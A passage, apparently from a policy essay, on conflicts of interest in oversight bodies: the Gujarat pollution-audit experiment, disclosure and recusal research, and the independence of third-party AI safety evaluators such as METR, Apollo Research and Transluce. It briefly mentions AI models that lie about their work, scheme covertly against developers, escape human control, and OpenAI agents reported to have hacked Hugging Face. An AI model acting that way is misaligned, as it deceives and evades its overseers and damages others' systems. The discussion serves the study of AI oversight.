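If the tied oncologist and the layperson both sit on the body and judge independently, at least one of them exposes the flaw about 69 percent of the time. If the layperson drops his objection whenever the oncologist seems content, the figure falls to 48 percent, the same as for the oncologist alone. The tied expert is therefore safest on a body where someone else is able to argue with her.

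The direction of a member's ties also matters. FDA advisers with interests in both a drug's sponsor and its competitors voted much like advisers with no ties, so a body may be able to use the expertise of such members without adding much bias. This works only if people in the field can go on to work for opposing sides. Research on former SEC lawyers, summarized on ProMarket, a website about business and regulation, found that they don't move to the leading firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, although the work takes similar skills and can pay equally well. A panel of former SEC lawyers would therefore have many ties to the defence side and almost none to investors, and appointing more of them would not correct the imbalance.

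### Judging a particular seat

The argument for seating someone with ties is stronger for some seats than for others.

| Question about the seat | The argument is strong if | The argument is weak if |
|---|---|---|
| What must the member know? | Details that people learn only by working in the field | How to read a consent form, or what risks the public would accept |
| Does the body already have this knowledge? | No member, employee or adviser has it | Insiders or staff already supply it |
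| Who else could do the job? | A serious search, including abroad and in related fields, found nobody | Nobody has searched, or competent people with weaker ties are available |
| How does the body get its information? | The regulated side volunteers it, partly because it wants advice | The body can demand it and punish concealment |
| What is the tie? | Old and small, or balanced by ties to competitors | Current, or a hoped-for job with the institution under review |
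| Can anyone check the member's judgement? | Other members or staff know enough to disagree | Everybody else defers to her |
| What is the seat for? | Expertise, with the member's ties in the open | Independence from the regulated side |

If a suitable expert without ties is available, the argument fails regardless of the answers to the other questions, because the body would be accepting bias for no benefit. If the rules reserve the seat for an outsider, the argument may justify adding another seat or changing this one's purpose, but not classifying an insider as an outsider.

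Brian Butcher's community seat on Ochsner's institutional review board does badly on this test. A medical centre's board already has scientists who can read a difficult protocol, and the community seat was supposed to bring in the public's view. His fifty years in research would have been a much better reason to give him one of the scientists' seats.

Suppose a panel oversees the country's only factory for a certain vaccine, none of its five members or their staff has worked in such a factory, and a search abroad has found nobody willing to serve. A retired engineer from the factory would probably improve the panel, as long as the panel listed her as an insider, kept her out of votes on equipment she had installed, and hired somebody who could tell when she was wrong.

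## Rules that make outside seats count

The retired engineer on the vaccine panel would be safe to appoint mainly because of the rules that govern her seat. Such rules can weaken the effect of a tie to the institution without excluding the person who has it. Some also help outside members who have no ties but lack information or votes. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India on pollution auditors, who were not board members.

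### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and report the results to the factory and the state regulator.

The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But the plant always chose the next auditor, so a firm with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 ($480)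 for an audit on average. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, about half of the plants, chosen at random, followed new rules that made four changes:

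1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

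The colleges also took measurements at plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the audits there were. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

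Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported about 85 percent of readings as legal, while the colleges found 56 percent. Under the new rules the figures were about 67 and 62 percent, so the gap shrank by roughly four-fifths. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more plants just under the particle limit than the colleges did. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new ones, so the improvement doesn't just reflect better firms joining the experiment.

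Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which seldom threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over a small violation but did so more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings lowered the estimate to 0.11.

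The experiment cannot show which of the four changes worked, because every plant in the new system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money. Checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors still win business. An auditor assigned at random still won't measure anything if the fee doesn't cover the cost. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump elsewhere. This suggests the bonus may have mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

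These auditors were contractors measuring a physical quantity, so a second team could test the same chimney and show that the first had got it wrong. When a member of an ethics board decides that a trial's risks are acceptable, there is no measurement to check. A second board might disagree with her because it has different values, so a bonus for matching its verdict would reward conformity. The accurate reports also reduced pollution only because a regulator with real powers read them. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

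### Disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. Disclosure is meant to reveal hidden ties so that listeners can discount what a conflicted person tells them. It is popular partly because it costs little and excludes nobody.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. They asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students acted as advisers, who examined the jar closely and suggested a value. The guessers always earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the guess was too high.

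Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full figures. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and advisers whose conflict was disclosed to the guessers suggested $24.16. The second group suggested about $7 more than their own private estimates, compared with about $3 more for the first. Disclosure made the guessers somewhat more sceptical, but not enough to offset the worse advice. With disclosure, their guesses were less accurate and they earned less, although the drop in earnings was only marginally significant.

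The researchers offer two explanations. An adviser may feel freer to exaggerate once she has warned the listener, or she may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism she expects. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied both explanations in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

The coin experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so ignoring inflated advice could make a guess less accurate. Cain also reports an experiment that used the sale prices of local houses, which people estimated more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested about $255,000.

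Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure and still feel more pressure to follow it. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2019), by the same researchers, found that people worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. The worry eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser. A panel could therefore have its secretary announce members' ties for them.

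The advisers in these experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest, but those in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) could. They helped someone estimate the number of filled dots in a grid, and chose whether to be paid for an accurate estimate or paid more for one that was much too high. When the choice stayed secret, 63 percent of advisers chose the payment that rewarded high estimates, compared with 33 percent when they had to disclose it. Their advice was on average 62 dots too high with secrecy and 8 dots too high with disclosure. In a further experiment, advisers who could choose whether to disclose also avoided the conflict more often than those who couldn't disclose it.

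Disclosure seems most promising as a way to discourage members of oversight bodies from accepting new payments or making new investments. A scientist who expects to have to publish a consulting contract may turn it down, but she can't undo an old job or a friendship.

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias even when the adviser cannot avoid the conflict. According to Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, disclosure reminds people of the norms around them, so it reduces bias where the norm is to put clients first and increases it where the norm is to look after oneself. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the favourable experiments mostly made it obvious when an adviser was lying. In one, the system automatically punished bad advisers whenever the listener asked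 it to. Real advisers are often biased without knowing it, and nobody can prove the bias afterwards. Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but the objection is good, and it applies especially to a panel member, whose verdict is a matter of judgement.

Most of these experiments involved strangers giving advice for small sums, and none involved a committee. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021), a randomized field experiment with real patients, also gives little reason to expect patients to allow for a doctor's bias after a disclosure. On a committee, colleagues who know about a member's tie can discount her arguments but not her vote. Members can also evade disclosure by keeping a payment just below the reporting threshold. Cain notes that people will avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure even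 when doing so costs them money.

### Recusal and taking part without a vote

On the nine-member board from the earlier calculation, a bad proposal passed 67 percent of the time when one nominal outside member always sided with the three insiders. If she recuses herself, a majority of the remaining eight is still five, so the proposal passes only if at least two of the five genuine outsiders make a mistake, which happens about 26 percent of the time.

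If she takes part without voting, the others can still draw on her knowledge, but she can also persuade them. If she stays for the discussion and raises each outsider's chance of a mistake from 0.2 to 0.3, the bad proposal passes 47 percent of the time. It would be safer for her to answer questions and leave before the others deliberate.

This argument rests on reasoning rather than a test. The closest evidence is Lurie and colleagues' recount of FDA votes, which left out conflicted members' votes but not their influence on colleagues. Recusal is also easy to evade when members decide whether they have a conflict. Two members can trade favours, each withdrawing from her own friend's case and voting for the other member's friend. A company could also force a strict member to withdraw by offering her laboratory a grant.

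### Cooling-off periods and single terms

A cooling-off period after service makes a job with a regulated institution less attractive. Suppose such a job would pay a member $100,000 a year more than her present one for ten years. A one-year wait costs her a tenth of the gain, so most of the temptation remains. The wait may matter more if the institution won't hold the job open. A cooling-off period before service keeps out people who have just left a regulated institution, but their friendships and habits of thought can easily outlast it.

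The study of patent examiners shows why a body might want to make former members wait before working for a company they oversaw, but it didn't test such a rule. The finding that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers were tougher before joining specialist defence firms suggests that a ban could sometimes remove a reason to work hard. A company can get round the rule by hiring the former member through a law firm or trade association, or by paying her as a consultant if the rule covers only employment. The main drawback is that good candidates may refuse the seat, especially those early in their careers who can't afford to wait.

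A fixed term without renewal weakens loyalty to whoever controls reappointment, but it makes the member think sooner about her next job, so it works better alongside a cooling-off period. The term must also be long enough for her to learn the work. External members of the Bank of England's committee voted much like insiders for about their first year.

Here too the case rests on reasoning. Under Gujarat's old rules, false reports were common despite a three-year limit on auditing the same plant. The limit didn't stop auditors from wanting work from other plants, or from the same plant later. Similarly, whoever appoints a board could get round a single-term limit by promising a loyal member a seat elsewhere. A fixed term also gives little protection if a minister can dismiss members at will, as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did with all 17 members of the vaccine committee.

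### Who appoints, who pays and who does the checking

The strongest evidence for taking appointments away from the regulated side comes from Gujarat, although random assignment was only one of the changes made there. Coles and colleagues' finding that independent directors were stricter when they had joined before the chief executive also supports this remedy. But the new appointing authority may have aims of its own.

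A body could copy Gujarat more closely by drawing members by lot from a list of qualified people. In the earlier example, a chief executive who picked the friendliest of three candidates filled 78 percent of seats with sympathizers. A lottery would give sympathizers 40 percent of seats, the same as their share of the qualified candidates. Because the members would be only as independent as the list they were drawn from, the regulated side would then have reason to influence who gets onto it. A body with many cases could also assign them to reviewers by lot, which would at least stop a chair from giving a difficult study to an indulgent colleague.

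A separate budget and staff can make outside members less dependent on insiders for information. The Bank of England's external members have their own economists, but research on the members' votes doesn't isolate the economists' effect. In Gujarat, the central pool paid enough to cover real measurements, which the plants' own fees often did not. Proposals for a shared fund to pay AI evaluators have a similar aim. Whoever sets the budget can still cut it after an unwelcome decision, so a levy fixed some years in advance is safer than a yearly grant. Staff on loan from the regulated institutions would still have ties to them.

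Some of the money could pay for a version of Gujarat's repeat measurements, in which a second panel reviews a random sample of decisions without knowing the first panel's verdicts. A single disagreement would prove little, but if the first panel were more lenient in nearly every disputed case, somebody should ask why. Nobody in Gujarat tested the method on judgements, and a second review would roughly double the work on each sampled case.

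### More outsiders, and votes that people can see

Adding outside members makes it harder for insiders to outvote them and gives a nervous member a possible ally. The evidence that it improves oversight is mixed. Law and Hansen found no sign that public oversight made medical boards discipline more doctors, and Duchin and colleagues found that extra outside directors hurt companies that were hard to understand. Those being regulated can also fill the new seats with people who are outsiders only in name.

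A voting rule can make outside members harder to outvote. With two nominal outside members, the nine-member board passed every bad proposal. If a proposal also needs a majority of the six outside members, a bad one passes only about 18 percent of the time, because at least two of the four genuine outsiders must wrongly approve it. If each genuine outsider approves good proposals with probability 0.8, about 97 percent of those still pass. The rule would block more good proposals, about one in ten, on a board whose six outsiders are all genuine. These figures come from an invented board, so they show how the rule works but not how real members would respond to it.

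Publishing votes and dissents addresses the risk that a member gives way quietly or that the minutes leave out her objection. It also lets people outside the body look for bias. Researchers could link FDA advisers' payments to their votes only because transcripts recorded how each member had voted. The Bank of England's published votes show that outside members can dissent openly, but not that publication made them do so.

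Publishing votes has a drawback when members hope for future jobs, because it shows potential employers exactly who was helpful. Publishing reasons along with votes might reduce this problem, since a member would have to defend a lenient vote to other experts. Delaying publication would help less, because an employer could wait. Members can also evade a publication rule by settling the matter privately and then voting unanimously.

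### The remedies compared

In this table, "reasoning" means that the case rests on argument, or on studies that show the problem but do not test the remedy.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's package of assigned auditors, central pay, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses | Reviewers who depend on the regulated side for work and pay | Strong for hired auditors measuring pollution; untested for judgements | Fees and repeat visits |
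| Disclosure of ties a member could avoid | New payments and investments | Moderate: laboratory experiments | Some experts may decline useful work |
| Disclosure of ties a member cannot avoid | Hidden ties | Mixed: it reduced bias in some experiments and increased it in others | Possibly worse advice, and a false sense of safety |
| Recusal | A conflict over one decision | Reasoning, plus recounts of past votes | Loss of the member's knowledge |
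| Taking part without a vote | The same conflict, where the body needs the member's knowledge | Reasoning | She can still persuade others |
| Cooling-off period | Past employers and hoped-for jobs | Reasoning; studies of the problem conflict | Fewer willing candidates |
| Single fixed term | Loyalty to whoever controls reappointment | Reasoning | Loss of experienced members |
| Appointment by another party | Selection and loyalty | Moderate: part of the Gujarat package, plus studies of company boards | The new appointing authority may have its own agenda |
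| Separate budget and staff | Dependence on insiders for information | Weak: part of the Gujarat package, plus one central bank | Money |
| More than one outside member | Isolation and lack of votes | Mixed | Less expertise if the new members are poorly informed |
| Published votes and dissents | Quiet conformity and incomplete minutes | Weak: no comparison with and without publication | Members may vote to please an audience, including future employers |

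## Who reviews AI safety evaluations, and their ties to developers

In the Gujarat experiment, factories had to accept the pollution auditors that researchers assigned them, whereas AI companies mostly choose their own outside reviewers. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, experts worry about these reviewers' independence because OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets the work.

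A safety evaluation is a test or investigation of whether an AI system is dangerous or whether its safeguards work. Evaluators might give a model hacking tasks to see how much damage it could do, or watch for signs that it lies about its work. Developers run many of these evaluations themselves. A third-party evaluator is another organization that runs or checks them. An embedded assessor is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the developer for a period, with access to its internal systems.

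### Who decides and who only advises

Few of the bodies that review safety evaluations can decide anything.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | Delay the release of a model |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees, after Anthropic chose the first ones | Elect a majority of Anthropic's directors |
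| The EU's scientific panel on AI | The European Commission | Advise the EU's AI Office and warn it of serious risks |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI | UN member states, from the Secretary-General's shortlist | Publish assessments of the science |
| Third-party evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce | Each evaluator hires its own staff, but the developer usually chooses the evaluator | Test systems, check developers' claims and report |

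In 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave its committee the power to delay releases. The members come from OpenAI's board, so the research on company directors applies to them fairly directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its trust in 2023. Trustees cannot hold a financial stake in the company, and because they choose their own successors, its executives should have less influence over appointments over time. But the trust's power is indirect, so trustees who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

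The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider and to publish a declaration of their interests. The panel can formally warn the AI Office that a model poses a risk across the EU. The office, which is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, then decides what to do. The Commission also appoints the panel, so members who want another term have more reason to please the Commission than to please AI companies.

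METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced systems. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how AI systems behave and builds tools for that work. None of the three can stop a release. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

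Developers can benefit from these reviews even when they ignore the findings. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, wrote that third-party assessments may build confidence in safety claims, make the methods more independent and supplement the developers' expertise. Outside members of any oversight body have roughly the same three jobs, and the first, lending credibility, is again the easiest.

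### What counts as independent

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) says the accord doesn't specify what makes an auditor independent, who is qualified to be one or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so she would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors. Anyone can check her claim about the omissions against the accord, but her interest is a reason to be careful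 about her remedies, which include accreditation "where appropriate".

Desai imagines an evaluator that helped design the safety controls it is assessing. It would have to criticize its own work to write an unfavourable report. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin and to face independent review of their quality. These requirements are sensible, but an assessor could meet both and still depend on the developer for its fee, as Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories under the old rules.

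The accord gives no definition, so the companies can write their own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This is stricter than the accord, but Anthropic, the company under review, wrote the standard and decides who meets it. Operational independence is also hard to reconcile with embedding evaluators in the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems.

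The evaluators have proposed terms too. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organizations that includes METR. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published eleven days before the accord. They ask developers to use only evaluators that:

- no frontier AI company owns or governs
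- have no other significant commercial business with these companies
- accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings
- keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate possible conflicts of interest.

The signatories also want developers to embed several evaluators, protect them from retaliation and arrange funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Several signatories run organizations that could be hired for this kind of work, although everyone signed in a personal capacity.

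Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator, but the Forum's condition about commercial business could exclude it. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to help large companies adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff for this work. If the two companies' business together is significant, Accenture fails the condition. Accenture has no obvious reason to want a dangerous model on the market, but a report that discouraged companies from using Claude could reduce Accenture's sales.

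### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, were early adopters.

AEF-1 has a few general requirements and a checklist. The company whose system is under evaluation must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist includes questions about particular ties, such as whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

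The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. His November blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman 2026), criticized the Forum's members for their links to AI companies and to charities whose donors invest in those companies. People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In December he examined the standard and found what he called glaring loopholes.

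Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment question covers only work for the developer during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly ask about past interests too. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests that arose in the 48 months before submission. The FDA's disclosure form also covers jobs under negotiation.

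He gives three examples of people whose ties fall outside the question:

- One evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its safety report on the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, then worked on a METR report in May 2026 that evaluated OpenAI among others.

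The job talks are the most serious of the three because the evaluator might have gained from pleasing Anthropic while the assessment was under way. But Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR apparently revealed the talks even though the checklist's answer was no. Readers could therefore take them into account, though the conflict remained because the evaluator stayed on the team instead of being recused.

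It's also hard to tell which findings would have pleased Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome faster progress, while people worried about safety would not, so an evaluator hoping for a job there could have had reason to raise or lower the estimate.

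The examples of Hewitt and Cunningham are clearer evidence of a gap in the checklist than of bias. A former employee may still like his old colleagues, or he may have left because he distrusted them. He may also know where the company's records are weak. Disclosure would take very little effort in either case and would let readers consider these possibilities. Bak-Coleman is right that a standard for independence should cover recent jobs.

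Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although it requires disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. His example is Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. In November 2026, Goodfire became one of four embedded assessors at OpenAI, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, as the blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Bak-Coleman accepts that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

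A stake in a competitor might make an evaluator too harsh, which status tests designed to catch leniency can easily miss. It could also make the evaluator too lenient, since FDA advisers with ties to a drug company's competitors tended to favour that company's drug. On the American panels that write heart treatment guidelines, a member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

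To show how much the checklist could leave undisclosed, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves. He sets up an evaluation organization with money from a charity belonging to his father, an investor in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

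Like the New York Stock Exchange, AEF-1 backs up its list with a vaguer general test, in its case a requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. An evaluator who applied that requirement honestly would surely disclose a tie that the list misses. But people tend to answer the questions in front of them, and an evaluator who has ticked "no" to every question may not stop to consider what else a reader would want to know.

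### METR's funding and conflict policy

METR has avoided the most obvious tie, payment by the companies it reviews. On its "About" page, METR states that it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. On its *Featured Research* page, METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, including its August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

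Developers do, however, give METR access to their models and large amounts of free usage, which support its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. An evaluator that lost this would have to pay for usage and could not buy access to models the developer has not released.

METR's donors may also have interests in the AI companies. METR says its funding includes money from Schmidt Sciences and donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. Bak-Coleman finds this pattern across the Forum's members, with wealthy people investing in AI companies and also supporting charities that pay for evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil-company evaluator with similar links to BP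 and Shell.

The comparison is partly fair, since an investor who funds an evaluator through a charity still has a financial interest. But he doesn't connect any donor to a finding, and a donor's interest may not be financial. Someone who gives money to METR out of fear that AI will escape human control may prefer alarming reports, even if those reports lower the value of the donor's shares. METR's staff would then have reason to exaggerate danger rather than play it down. The staff's own beliefs could have the same effect, because people who believe that AI may cause a catastrophe are more likely to take a job looking for signs of one.

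Bak-Coleman calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims", so he is unlikely to share METR's view of which risks deserve attention. That difference in outlook matters little for the gaps he found in AEF-1, but it matters more for his suggestion that the whole group has only manufactured the appearance of independence.

METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Under the policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and what the person involved contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would trust the result materially less.

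This is much like the test English courts apply to judges. It can catch ties that no checklist mentions, such as a friendship or talks about a job. But METR's own staff have to imagine what the outsider would think. They know their colleague and probably trust her, so they may underestimate how bad the tie would look to a stranger. METR could ask someone outside its field to make the judgement instead.

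### Moves between organizations

Career histories link the evaluators to developers, donors and one another. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. He now runs Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. Rajiv Dattani is on METR's board and was previously its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce.

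Ties among evaluators may help them share information and raise doubts, as ties within company audit committees seem to do. But they are a drawback when one evaluator is supposed to give a second opinion on another's work. If METR and Transluce reach the same conclusion about a model, readers learn less from their agreement than they would if the two had different backgrounds, methods and supporters. The Forum's signatories partly recognize this problem, since they ask developers to choose evaluators with differing viewpoints.

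Outsiders can also benefit when evaluators' staff go to work for developers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni worked at Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Someone with that history may understand better than most employees what evaluators need to know, although OpenAI could reasonably worry about divided loyalties if that person had access to its secrets.

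### Dependence on future access

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to evaluate its models again. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this problem. Unlike a consultant, who can look for other clients after losing one, an evaluator depends on the handful of companies that build the most advanced models and has little to evaluate without access to them.

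SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Reuters reports that SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after the review. There may be a good reason to build trust in stages, but SecureBio knows while it is judging Anthropic that the company will soon decide whether to loosen these restrictions.

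METR's experience is more encouraging. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the sample size and wording of the staff survey Anthropic had relied on (METR, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the most extensive access of any of its evaluators.

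METR remained critical afterwards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This record suggests that criticism does not automatically end a relationship. It can't show whether METR would have been harsher if its access had been guaranteed, and a developer may find some criticism useful because it makes the favourable conclusions more believable.

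Working for several developers should make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, as ties to competing companies seem to do for FDA advisers. METR and some other evaluators already work with more than one developer. But Reuters reports that one measure discussed in the autumn of 2026 would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The companies want to keep their secrets from rivals. If the rule applied to a whole organization rather than to individual staff, it would make a small evaluator depend heavily on a single developer.

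No study yet links any of these ties to the results of AI evaluations. Researchers who studied the FDA had thousands of votes by different people on the same questions. There are few AI evaluators, and they often test different models in different ways, so it is hard to tell whether a report is mild because of the evaluator's ties or because the model is safe.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It advises governments and has no power over companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized its 2026 preliminary report in a Tech Policy Press article, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

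They worry about influence from both industry and governments. Member states appoint the panel, and it has to publish in time for a series of political meetings whose dates it doesn't control. The report lists its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from technology. But it doesn't disclose the amounts, the conditions of the funding or the interests of individual members.

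Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they object that readers cannot check. Other scientific bodies provide more checks. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its authors' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The EU's AI panel must also publish declarations.

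Some of Tucker and colleagues' objections concern evidence and outlook rather than money. They object that the report relies heavily on evidence from developers and organizations close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves. They count as such evidence forecasts of how quickly AI systems are progressing to longer tasks, the kind of estimate METR is best known for. They also think the report gives too much space to catastrophic risks and too little to the harms of existing systems, and that this reflects the research interests of some prominent members.

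A panel's choice of topics can reflect who sits on it. It may also reflect a reasonable judgement that a less likely danger deserves more attention if it would be far worse. Tucker and colleagues make a good case that the panel should explain how it chose its topics, but they do not show that it got the balance wrong.

The panel's critics also have some connections. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts, so readers know more about the critics' possible conflicts than about those of the panel's members.

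Publishing declarations would be cheap and easy. Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on recusal, and pooled funding, so that no single government could claim to have paid for a particular report. Their proposal to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat would be harder to carry out. The secretariat belongs to a UN office with its own policies to promote, and member states would have to agree to the change.

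### Bans on equity and a shared fund

Two proposals would remove financial ties instead of just requiring people to disclose them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. A lead auditor could still invest in a fund that holds the company's shares among hundreds of others. Once an AI company is listed on the stock market, a ban on indirect holdings could exclude almost anyone with a pension.

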